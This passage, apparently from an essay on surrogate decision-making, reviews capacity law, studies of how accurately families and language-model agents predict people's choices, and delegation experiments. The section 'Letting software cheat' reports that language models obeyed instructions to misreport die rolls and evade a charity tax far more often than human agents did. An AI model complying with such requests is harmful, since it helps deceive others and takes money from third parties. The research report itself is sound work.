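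The Supreme Court explained section 4 in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James was seriously ill in intensive care, and the hospital wanted permission to withhold treatments such as resuscitation if he got worse. His family disagreed. Lady Hale held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, although his wishes needn't prevail. The court thought the first judge had been right to weigh what James's life meant to him as well as his chances of recovery. It still dismissed his widow's appeal, because his condition had become much worse by the time the Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital.

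In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), the patient's likely decision carried more weight. Paul Briggs, a police officer, was in a minimally conscious state after a road accident. His doctors wanted to continue treatment, but his wife said he would have refused it. Mr Justice Charles agreed with her and ruled that tube feeding was no longer in Briggs's best interests. A court dealing with Ruth would have to separate her choice from her preference, but the judge here did not, because nothing suggested that Briggs would have refused treatment while hoping to be overruled.

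The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than English law. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), it interprets the right to equal recognition before the law in the UN disability convention to mean that states should replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with systems that support people in deciding for themselves. It also says that if it isn't practicable to find out what someone wants even after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests. The committee's comments don't legally bind governments, though the United Kingdom has ratified the convention.

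The committee's rule forbids a surrogate to override what he believes a person wants because he thinks something else would be better for her, whereas section 4 sometimes allows it. But the phrase "will and preferences" covers two things that usually agree, and the comment doesn't explain what to do when they conflict. Ruth's will is to refuse, but her preference is for her children to ignore her refusal. Margo's earlier will conflicts with her present preference, and an interpreter could reasonably give priority to either.

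Lawmakers have since moved in the committee's direction, though unevenly. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, recommended that section 4 give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings. Parliament left this out when it amended the Act in 2019. Ireland dropped the best interests test altogether. Under its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which came into force in April 2023, anyone who intervenes must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's past and present will and preferences. In Ireland, Helen would not have to show that rehabilitation was best for her mother, but she would have to persuade others that the stairlift was better evidence of what Ruth wanted than Ruth's four years of refusals.

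## How accurately others predict what a person wants

Researchers have tested how well surrogates predict what patients want, usually by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients who can still answer for themselves. Each patient says which treatments she would want, and someone close to her separately guesses her answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The review covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or prolong the patient's life. In one, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine.

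Surrogates predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time, according to the summary in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law. A later review of studies relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. Within one study of 60 pairs, accuracy averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

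Evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict more accurately after talking with the patient about treatment. Two small studies in the dementia review found that surrogates were more accurate after discussing preferences with the patient or hearing her discuss her values, but the 2006 review found no significant improvement. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that these conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In interviews for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates said that earlier conversations had made them confident of deciding correctly. These conversations may therefore increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy.

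### When the commonest answer does better

An accuracy of 68% sounds better than tossing a coin, but a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the patient in particular. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about emergency treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. The table compares them, in three of the four scenarios, with an imaginary surrogate who always gives the commonest answer among patients:

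| Would the patient want... | Real surrogates | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% |
| a procedure to remove the clot, or the drug? | 87% | 90.5% |
| to join a standard drug trial, or take the drug? | 74% | 78.5% |

In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. Five did not, and the surrogates recognised only one of these five. Researchers correct for this kind of easy agreement with a statistic called kappa:

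kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients wanted the drug 97.5% of the time, and surrogates predicted equally often that they would, so the two would agree by chance in about 95.1% of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). They agreed in 96%, which gives a kappa of about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, about another kind of trial, kappa was −0.02.

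These figures are a slightly unfair test of the families. There were only five refusals, so one more mistake would change kappa a lot, and few people discuss clot removal in advance. But the figures show why we can't tell from average accuracy whether a surrogate knows the patient or only knows what most patients want, which matters most when the patient wants something unusual.

### Knowing what someone would choose and acting on it

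Some surrogates may also know what the patient would choose but decide on something else. In one study of mainly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, describe four perspectives a surrogate can take. Helen could ask what she would want if she were in her mother's bed, what would be best for Ruth, what Ruth would choose, or what would suit Helen herself. They propose that people consider all four and weight each according to factors such as how serious the decision is and whether they will have to justify it.

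Studies of accuracy count only the third perspective as success. If Helen decides to pay for the rehabilitation because she thinks it is best for Ruth, a researcher records an error, just as if Helen had misunderstood her mother.

In two experiments published in 2022, the psychologists Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich tested whether people know what someone else would choose separately from whether they act on that knowledge. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes the experiments. Participants faced choices such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. In the first experiment, they saw what six computer algorithms, which differed in how much they avoided risk, had picked in similar cases. They then predicted what the algorithms would pick next, and 82% of their predictions were right.

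In the second experiment, new participants did the same for strangers from the first experiment. They correctly predicted about 80% of the strangers' choices. But when they chose on a stranger's behalf, they picked what that person wanted only 76% of the time.

Smith and Krajbich tracked participants' mouse movements to find out why. Participants often moved the mouse towards the option they wanted themselves before correcting course. In *Predicting and choosing for others* (2020), a poster about the same work, Smith and Krajbich report that people's own preferences and the average payoff of each option both affected the mouse earlier when people were choosing than when they were predicting. Participants also tended to choose what they thought the other person should choose to earn the most, so the four-point gap may reflect some deliberate benevolence as well as bias.

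A person's own tastes can affect her predictions too. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in iScience*, describes an experiment that shifted people's attitudes to risk and found that they use their own way of deciding to predict what others will do, though apparently not when those others have very strong risk preferences. Predicting others this way helps explain why Smith and Krajbich's surrogates did better with people who resembled them.

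The surrogates in these experiments did better than most families in the medical studies, but their task was easier. They had just watched the other person make several decisions of the same kind, while few family members have ever seen the patient decide about a treatment such as a ventilator.

### Predicting from groups and from a person's writing

If families predict no better than someone guessing the most common answer, a statistical model of what similar patients want might do as well as families and cause less distress. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a model, called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they would survey large numbers of people about imaginary medical cases and record their age, religion, education, values and experiences. When a patient could no longer decide, the model would estimate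 how likely someone like her was to want each treatment. Rid and Wendler expected the model to predict an average person's wishes at least as accurately as surrogates do.

A predictor based on what similar patients want would do worse for a patient whose preferences differ from theirs. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on material from the patient herself. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of writing. They expect this personalised predictor to be more accurate than one based on similar patients, because similarly trained models have had some success in predicting people's preferences outside medicine. That success is a reason to test the predictor, but it doesn't show that it would work in a hospital.

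*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that producing text that resembles a patient's writing is a different task from predicting her medical choices. A model may find relevant evidence if she wrote about treatment, risk or her religious convictions, but if she wrote only about gardening, it can match her style and still wrongly predict whether she would want a ventilator. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends using such models partly because human surrogates are often inaccurate and find these decisions very stressful.

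Researchers have begun to test how well language models, which they call digital twins, imitate individuals, mostly outside medicine. One large dataset, described in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), contains the answers of 2,058 people to 500 questions each. Researchers give a model most of a person's answers and test how well it predicts 88 that they held back.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. Average errors were often low, but many of the models made predictions close to the average person's answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. A model that predicts the average answer for everyone will be nearly right about most people, just as the imaginary surrogate was about the stroke drug. Researchers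 have to check its predictions for unusual people to find out whether it can distinguish between individuals.

### Instructions or past choices

A person who can still speak for herself can instruct her agent or show him her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods using an AI agent, a language model that makes choices for someone. They published the paper in March 2026 and revised it in September.

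The 267 participants, all American adults, each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Ellis and Huang counted how often each agent made the same choice as the participant.

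| What the agent received | Matched the person's new choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the model wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Past choices were a better guide than instructions, but only by three percentage points. Two past choices were enough to guide the agent as well as the instructions did, provided they weren't choices on which nearly everyone agrees. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well as the agent, at 75%.

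The third row of the table suggests that the difficulty is in writing the instructions. Words can convey nearly as much as the choices, but people left a lot out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the model's averaged 1,546. People with less orderly preferences had more trouble. For instance, some prefer a guaranteed prize to a good chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the odds of both shrink in proportion. For each such pattern in a person's early choices, the agent given her instructions was 4.1 points less accurate, while the agent given her choices was 2.6 points less accurate.

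Participants also had to choose between two agents. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most participants picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate.

When a person's instructions conflicted with their past choices, the Claude agent followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Following the instructions may be right even though they predict choices less accurately on average. Suppose a woman knows that she always takes the safe lottery and regrets it, so she writes, "I'm too timid; take more risks for me than I would." If she then plays safe in the new lotteries, an agent that copies her timidity will score better than one that does as she asked. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear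 what people truly prefer when what they say differs from what they choose.

Some people seem to want an agent that doesn't copy them. In another experiment with lotteries, described in TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, most people were willing to let an algorithm choose the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer were willing to use one that tried to choose what their past choices suggested. They may have wanted to do better than they would have alone, or they may have doubted that the second algorithm could predict what they wanted.

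### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested a language model on choices between whole lives in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (April 2026). They wrote short life stories covering work, family, income and age at death. They showed people pairs of these stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves, and they gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. Their main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population.

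They report correlations, but each life in a pair was about equally likely to be chosen, so these translate roughly into rates of agreement:

| Who or what predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person who read the same two stories | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person's answer four weeks apart | 74% |

The last row shows that an agent can't be expected to reach 100% accuracy. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. An agent who knew someone's settled preferences perfectly would be right about 85% of the time, because they would match the other 70% of answers and half of the random ones. Some of the mistakes attributed to medical surrogates must also occur because patients would have answered differently on another day.

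GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than a random fellow citizen did, but this doesn't mean it had identified her individual preferences. Its answers varied less than a person's, and it tended to choose what most people preferred. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of the pairs of lives. But in the average pair, a fifth of people truly preferred the other life. Telling the model a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children made no meaningful difference, even when it was also given her answers to eight questions about her attitudes. The researchers say their study can't establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

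Used without reasoning, GPT-5.4 estimated the value in income of a longer life, and of avoiding hardship at work, to within 50% of the value people's own choices implied. Such estimates of the typical preference may be enough for a planner deciding for a whole population, but Helen needs to know what one woman wants.

The study also assumes that people rank two lives the same way whatever other options are available, and explicitly sets aside the problems raised by Kőszegi and Rabin and by Bernheim and colleagues. This assumption is fairly safe here because choosing a life in a story takes nothing from anyone, but it is less safe when choosing the better option means spending a daughter's savings.

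### Copying a choice she would rather not have made for her

Nearly all of these studies score an agent on whether his choice matches the one the person makes or says she would make. This scoring can't detect when an agent matches a choice that she would rather he didn't make for her. Suppose that before her stroke Ruth had joined one of the medical studies, and a researcher had asked whether she would want six months of rehabilitation at her children's expense. She would have said no. A son who predicted this would be marked right, and Helen would be marked wrong for deciding to pay, even though Ruth might be delighted to wake up in the rehabilitation unit.

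More data about Ruth would not necessarily help. Thirty years of her letters would include her telling her children not to waste money on her. A model trained on those letters could generate a refusal of the treatment in her own words, and the more closely it imitated her, the more likely a refusal would be.

The problem is probably small for lotteries, since most people won't mind much who picks the gamble, although some do fear regret. It may be larger in medicine, where patients worry about being a burden. To measure it, researchers could add a question to the usual scenarios, asking the patient how she would feel if she learned that her daughter had decided each way without consulting her. The daughter would try to predict this answer as well as the patient's choice. The patient's answers would have to stay confidential so that her daughter didn't treat them as instructions.

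People may imagine their feelings badly, so a better test would use real outcomes. It could work like this:

1. Each participant makes a series of choices and writes instructions for an agent. Some decisions are ones in which being the chooser may matter, such as dividing money with a stranger. Others are lotteries, for comparison.
2. A friend, an agent with her past choices and an agent with her instructions each say what she should get in a new set of decisions.
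3. A coin toss determines which option she actually receives. Nobody consults her or tells her what the agents recommended.
4. She rates what she received, knowing that her rating can't change anything.
5. For each agent, the researchers average her ratings over the cases in which the coin happened to give her what that agent recommended.

The coin toss lets the researchers score every agent on the same people without giving anyone both options. With the values used earlier for the two Normas, who make identical choices, the results would be:

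| What the agent recommends | Matches her choice | Value to the selfish Norma | Value to the generous Norma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the money | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Giving her everything | No | 10 | 1 |

An agent that always copied a person's choice would match both the generous Norma and the selfish one perfectly. In the new test, it would do well by the generous Norma but give the selfish one half of what she could have had. Across many participants, it would do well in the lotteries, but it would fall behind in the divisions of money if enough people were like the selfish Norma.

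In Bernheim and colleagues' sharing games, a computer assigned divisions of money and participants rated them, but no one tried to predict what a particular participant would like to be given. In a study that added such predictions, Bernheim and colleagues' method of weighing separate feelings would also be more reliable than a single rating of satisfaction.

Ratings of this kind would miss anything she cares about but never learns of. The researchers could tell her afterwards exactly what happened to everyone and ask whether she is glad it was done.

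Hospitals could not choose a patient's treatment at random, but they could ask patients who recover, such as Ruth once she woke up, what they think of the decisions their surrogates made. They could not ask patients who died after a surrogate declined treatment, so hospitals would learn more about the treatments surrogates accepted than about those they refused.

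## What happens to moral restraint when someone else chooses

An agent who gives the selfish Norma all $10 gives her what she most wants but leaves her friend with nothing. When Norma divided the money herself, she gave her friend $5 because she would have felt guilty keeping it all. If the agent assumes that this guilt no longer matters when he chooses for her, he will take $5 from her friend that Norma would not have taken herself. The same problem arises when a guest gets the best chair at the garden party, because somebody else then has a worse one.

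### Hiring someone else to be selfish

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested whether people use agents in this way. In three laboratory experiments, participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Someone who hires repeatedly never has to ask for a selfish division, because she can keep hiring the agent whose divisions leave her with the most.

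Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility. The person who delegates feels less responsible because she didn't divide the money, and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. The recipient gets less, although neither the person nor the agent feels they refused to share.

An agent can also get a person more money without easing her conscience. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers ended up with a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether or not they had to use one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that responders may have accepted worse offers because a refusal would also have cost the delegate his fee, so the larger share doesn't prove that anyone's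 scruples weakened.

Keeping the decision doesn't always make people more generous, either. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. This may be because people who feel uneasy about keeping the money delegate, so those who decide for themselves are the ones who feel no unease. The result is compatible with Hamman and colleagues' finding, but it means that knowing an agent made a decision isn't enough to predict how generous it will be.

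*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of research, cites an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed, and other work in which delegation led to selfishness and cheating. Even a person with good intentions may not be able to get an agent to act on them. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), participants who hired agents set targets that took account of a third party, but on average the agents took money from the third party. The targets influenced what the agents did, but nobody could enforce them, and the agents earned a flat wage.

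### Whom people punish

Bartling and Fischbacher measured how much blame a person avoids by delegating. They put participants in groups of four: a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. The dictator could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. He could also leave this decision to the delegate, who then had to choose. Both divisions totalled 20 points, so the unfair one only moved 8 points from the receivers to the other two.

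One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Receivers said in advance what they would do in each situation. In other versions of the game, the dictator could delegate to a die instead of a person, or could be unfair only by delegating.

| What led to the division | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the possible delegate |
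|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegate chose the unfair division, which the dictator couldn't choose himself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Die produced the unfair division | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Delegate chose the fair division | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A dictator who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair division. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Dictators who delegated also earned more, averaging 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for those who chose the fair division and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When other participants played the game ten times, receivers did not learn to punish the dictators more.

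The dictator still took some of the blame. He lost more when his delegate was unfair than the delegate lost when the dictator was unfair (1.31 points against 0.75), presumably because he could have made sure that the receivers got their 5 points. But he lost far less when the delegate was fair, even though he had delegated the choice in both cases, which suggests that the receivers were punishing him partly for his luck.

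Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each player raised the probability of the unfair division. Let *p*₀ be the probability that an observer gives it before anyone acts, and *p*₁ the probability after the dictator delegates. If the delegate then chooses it, and *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀,

dictator's share of responsibility = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)

and the rest belongs to the delegate. If delegating did not raise the probability, the dictator's share is zero. In the main version of the game, 39% of groups ended with the unfair division, and 40% of delegates chose it. If observers expected this, the dictator's share was (0.40 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 2%. He received about 25% of the punishment that fell on the two of them.

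Their measure predicted punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions did, but it is a doubtful guide to what people deserve because it compares the dictator's choice with what people usually do. If nearly all dictators chose the unfair division themselves, one who delegated to somebody 80% likely to choose it would have lowered its probability, and the measure would assign him no responsibility. It seems fairer to compare what a dictator did with what he could have done. The dictator who delegated in the experiment could have reduced the probability of an unfair division to zero, but he let it rise to 40%. On this comparison, his share of responsibility is 40%, which is more than the receivers gave him.

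Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman that shows even more clearly that people can judge an indirect act too leniently. A dictator could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with the recipient. The intermediary had no choice, yet observers punished the dictator less than one who kept $10 from the recipient directly.

### Letting software cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people become less honest when they can delegate a task without spelling out what they want. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents, while honest reporting would earn 35 on average.

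In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a computer program report them. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for what it should report for each number. Others chose whether it would learn from example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported their rolls | Honest |
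|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

The results were much the same in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people who give a program examples or goals can benefit from a lie without having to spell it out. People who chose the dishonest examples probably knew what would happen, because a separate group generally predicted correctly what the program would learn from each set. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Some people may also have thought a dial marked "maximize profit" meant they were allowed to use it.

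Suppose a woman reports her own die rolls honestly but sets the dial to profit when a program reports for her. The setting may show that she prefers profit and is honest only because lying makes her uncomfortable, or it may show only what she does when she can avoid thinking about the lie. If she had to write "report a six whatever I roll", she might refuse, and she might also be ashamed to learn what her program had done. An agent who knows about both her honest reports and her dial setting still has to decide which better reflects her preference, and the program's false reports would be false even if she does prefer profit.

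In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people did this for the die task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. There was no clear evidence that people asked software to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. In another task, people reported earnings on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked for slightly more cheating from software, intending it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

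The agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. These models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Adding a warning reduced the cheating, and the most effective warning explicitly forbade the particular lie.

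People can also get a dishonest agent without giving any instructions. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants how human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls, the participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds. An agent who inferred from being chosen that his employer wanted him to cheat would probably be right, but the charity in the tax task would lose as much money as if the employer had told him to.

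Other people may not excuse an unfair choice just because software made it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged an unfair division less appropriate when a machine made it on somebody's behalf than when a human did. This doesn't show how much they blame the person the machine acted for.

### When responsibility comes back to the person

Suppose a host leads a guest to the best chair without asking her. She didn't appoint him, she didn't know what he was going to do, and she could hardly have stopped him. If another guest with a bad back needed that chair, he should complain to the host.

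Now suppose she brings an assistant and tells him to get her the best chair. She chose him, knew what her instruction meant, and could have added "unless someone else needs it", so the guest with the bad back has the same complaint against her as if she had taken the chair herself. She may feel less embarrassed, but feeling less responsible doesn't make her less responsible. Comerford and Lades's formula includes only the feeling, so by that formula, the errand would be a success if she sat down with a clear conscience.

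Someone who appoints an agent isn't responsible for everything he does. If she asked him to find her a seat at a party and he pushed an old man out of the way, most of the blame is his. She would deserve more of it if he had done this at the last two parties and she had brought him again, because she would know what to expect, and saying nothing would have much the same effect as telling him to do it. Asking him not to tell her how he gets the chairs wouldn't reduce her blame, since she would only need to ask this if she suspected something.

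Responsibility can also return to someone after an agent has acted for them. Once the host has seated her, the guest can see that the man with the bad back is standing and offer him the chair. If she stays seated, she is choosing to keep it. She has some excuse, since giving it up might offend the host, but she can no longer claim that she had no say.

This makes it harder to benefit the selfish Norma than it seemed. Having everything was worth 10 to her only if she had nothing left to decide, as when a computer assigned the money in Bernheim and colleagues' games. But if her aunt leaves her everything, she can still write her friend a cheque, and if she doesn't, her guilt may return. An agent who wanted her to enjoy the money without guilt would have to make it difficult for her to share. Calling this help would be strange, even if she ended up happier, and it would treat her friend even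 worse.

### The agent has reasons too

The agent may also suffer for what he does on her behalf, and anyone who appoints an agent to do what her own conscience forbids is asking him to ignore his. Norma would feel 8 points of guilt if she took everything herself. If a friend takes it for her and feels just as guilty, the guilt has only moved from her to the friend. Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates had to make a decision but could choose a fair one, and they lost nearly 4 points when they chose unfairly. Many of Köbis and colleagues' human agents gave up money because they would not cheat for someone else.

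Sen describes a doctor who has one dose of medicine and two sick children who need it. Her difficulty doesn't come from anyone's selfishness, and Sen thinks she may reasonably prefer a lottery to choosing between the children. Their wishes can't settle the matter, because each would presumably want the dose.

If the doctor cared only about which child got the medicine, a lottery could not be better than both of her other options. With equal chances,

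value of the lottery = ½ × value of treating the first child + ½ × value of treating the second

and this average can't be higher than the larger of the two values. So if she strictly prefers the lottery, she must care about how the decision comes about. She may think it fair to give both children a chance, or she may not want to be the person who passed one of them over. To tell these reasons apart, we could ask whether she would be content for a colleague simply to pick a child. That would spare her the choice, but it would not give the children equal chances.

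The doctor's reluctance to choose between the children can lead to more deaths. Suppose the dose would save the first child 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and that neither would survive without it. Giving it to the first child saves 90 lives in 100 such cases, while a lottery saves 75 on average. Her wish to avoid a painful decision would be hard to defend to the parents of the fifteen more children who die. It would be more convincing to say that the second child also deserved a chance, though people disagree about how many lives that is worth. When the children's chances are equal, a lottery saves as many lives on average as choosing does, so she can spare herself the choice without harming either child.

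The doctor's lottery differs from the die in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. The dictator could have chosen a fair division but gambled on getting more for himself, so the receivers had good reason to blame him for the result. The doctor can't save both children by dividing the dose, and she gains nothing whichever child wins.

### A preference, or a limit on what an agent may do

One might say that an agent should respect a person's moral restraint only because she wants him to. This view works well for many scruples. A vegetarian's friend shouldn't order her a steak, even if he sees nothing wrong with eating meat and she would love the taste. He has no reason to deny himself a steak, so the restriction comes from her convictions and not from a rule that binds everyone. The view also stops the agent from imposing scruples she doesn't have. If he thinks it greedy to accept the last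 mango and she doesn't, he shouldn't refuse it for her.

But this view makes other people's protection depend on Norma's motives. If she shares because she cares about her friend, the agent must share too, but if she shares only to avoid guilt, he may take everything. Her friend has done nothing to deserve less in the second case. An agent acting for a man with no scruples would be allowed to take a chair from an invalid. Most people would think this wrong without knowing anything about the man he works for.

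When a person owes somebody something, such as tax or a truthful report of a die roll, moral restraint plausibly limits what anyone may do for her, because she can't authorise an agent to take what she has no right to take herself. Even a sincere wish to be rid of the obligation is no reason for an agent to ignore it.

However, people often hold back more than they have to. A guest may give up a chair that nobody else needs, and Norma may have no duty to split the $10 equally. If her friend has no claim to half, an agent who keeps it all for Norma wrongs nobody. The friend loses only a favour that Norma would have done out of guilt. The agent can't work out from other people's claims whether Norma would want to do that favour, so he still needs to know why she shares.

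The two views can therefore apply to different parts of the same decision. The agent must respect Norma's obligations to others whatever she prefers, and should follow her preferences about how much more to do. People disagree, however, about where the obligations end. Norma's guilt may be evidence that her friend has a claim, and an agent who dismisses it as an unpleasant effect of choosing would be ignoring that evidence. But people also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, so her guilt doesn't prove that the friend has a claim.

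Restraint that comes only from embarrassment can still be useful to others. At a party where nobody likes to be seen taking the best chair, it may stay free for a guest with a bad back. A guest who sends an assistant to take it gets a better seat, but if every guest does this, the chair goes to whoever has the fastest assistant, and the one with the bad back will probably have to stand. Köbis and colleagues similarly argue that dishonesty could become more common just because software makes delegation easier, even if people are no more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

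An agent who isn't sure whether taking something for Norma would wrong someone else can sometimes ask that person. Asking Norma's friend about the money, unlike asking Norma, doesn't make Norma the chooser again. The friend has an interest in the answer and may claim more than her due. But she may also tell him that Norma promised her half, which he could not have learned from Norma's choices.

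## When to follow the choice, the preference or a reconstruction

Suppose Norma's agent has paid whatever Norma owes her friend and must decide what to do with the rest of the money. He could do what Norma would have done, do what she would most like someone to do for her, or act on a fuller account of her values and circumstances. These policies rest on different ideas of what an agent is for.

### Why a person's decision can settle the matter

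*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) describes two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob has had a stroke but understands his situation, and he refuses the tube because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Carl refuses just as firmly, but he is unsure where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Nobody has ever judged Carl able to make such decisions, so he left no earlier instructions.

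Bob's doctor must not operate, because Bob doesn't want the operation. Carl's surrogate may also decide against an operation purely because Carl doesn't want it. Forcing it on him might distress him so much that he would be worse off than without it, and it may be good for him to have some control over his life.

Groll argues that their wishes still play different roles. Carl's wish is one part of what is good for him, and his surrogate weighs it against the other parts. If it outweighs them, Groll calls it "substantially decisive". Bob's refusal is "structurally decisive", meaning it works like an order that only he can give. Once Bob has refused, the benefits of the tube no longer bear on whether the doctor may operate, so she doesn't have to decide whether his refusal outweighs them.

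Suppose the doctor tells Bob that she has weighed everything and decided against the operation because he opposes it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can fairly object that the decision wasn't hers to make. Groll concludes that she can disrespect Bob's will even when she does what he wants because he wants it. An order also differs from evidence. A colleague's word gives her no reason to believe a claim she knows is false, but Bob's order can give her a reason to obey even when she knows that obeying will do him no good.

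This is a stronger reason to follow a choice than the choice's value as evidence of well-being, since better evidence about Bob's well-being can't defeat it. But it applies only to decisions people have actually made about the matter at hand. The grandmother has taken the small slice many times without telling the waiter to bring her one, so her past picks are evidence rather than orders. If she says "the small one, please", she has given him an order. Groll adds that having the authority to refuse something doesn't always mean having the authority to demand it. Bob can refuse surgery, but a surgeon may have her own reasons not to perform an operation he asks for.

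### What it is worth to decide for oneself

Choosing can also be valuable apart from what a person gets by it. Sen often uses the example of fasting. A man who fasts may eat no more than a man who is starving, but only the man who fasts has turned food down. If a friend locks the kitchen to help him fast, he eats what he would have eaten anyway but can no longer turn food down.

Measuring how much people value deciding for its own sake is hard, because they may want to keep a decision only because they expect to make it well. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a two-part experiment that separates these motives. Each participant first held the right to make a decision that affected her own earnings and a partner's. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in before she would hand the decision over, where more effort made success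 more likely. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up were equally attractive to her. Later she put a cash value on the gambles that the two arrangements produced, with no decision left to make.

Suppose, for example, that the gamble she gets by keeping the decision is worth $10 to her in itself, and the one she gets by handing it over is worth $12. She was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over, so being in charge must have been worth $2 to her. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication, by Buffat and colleagues in 2023, which confirmed the results for individuals.

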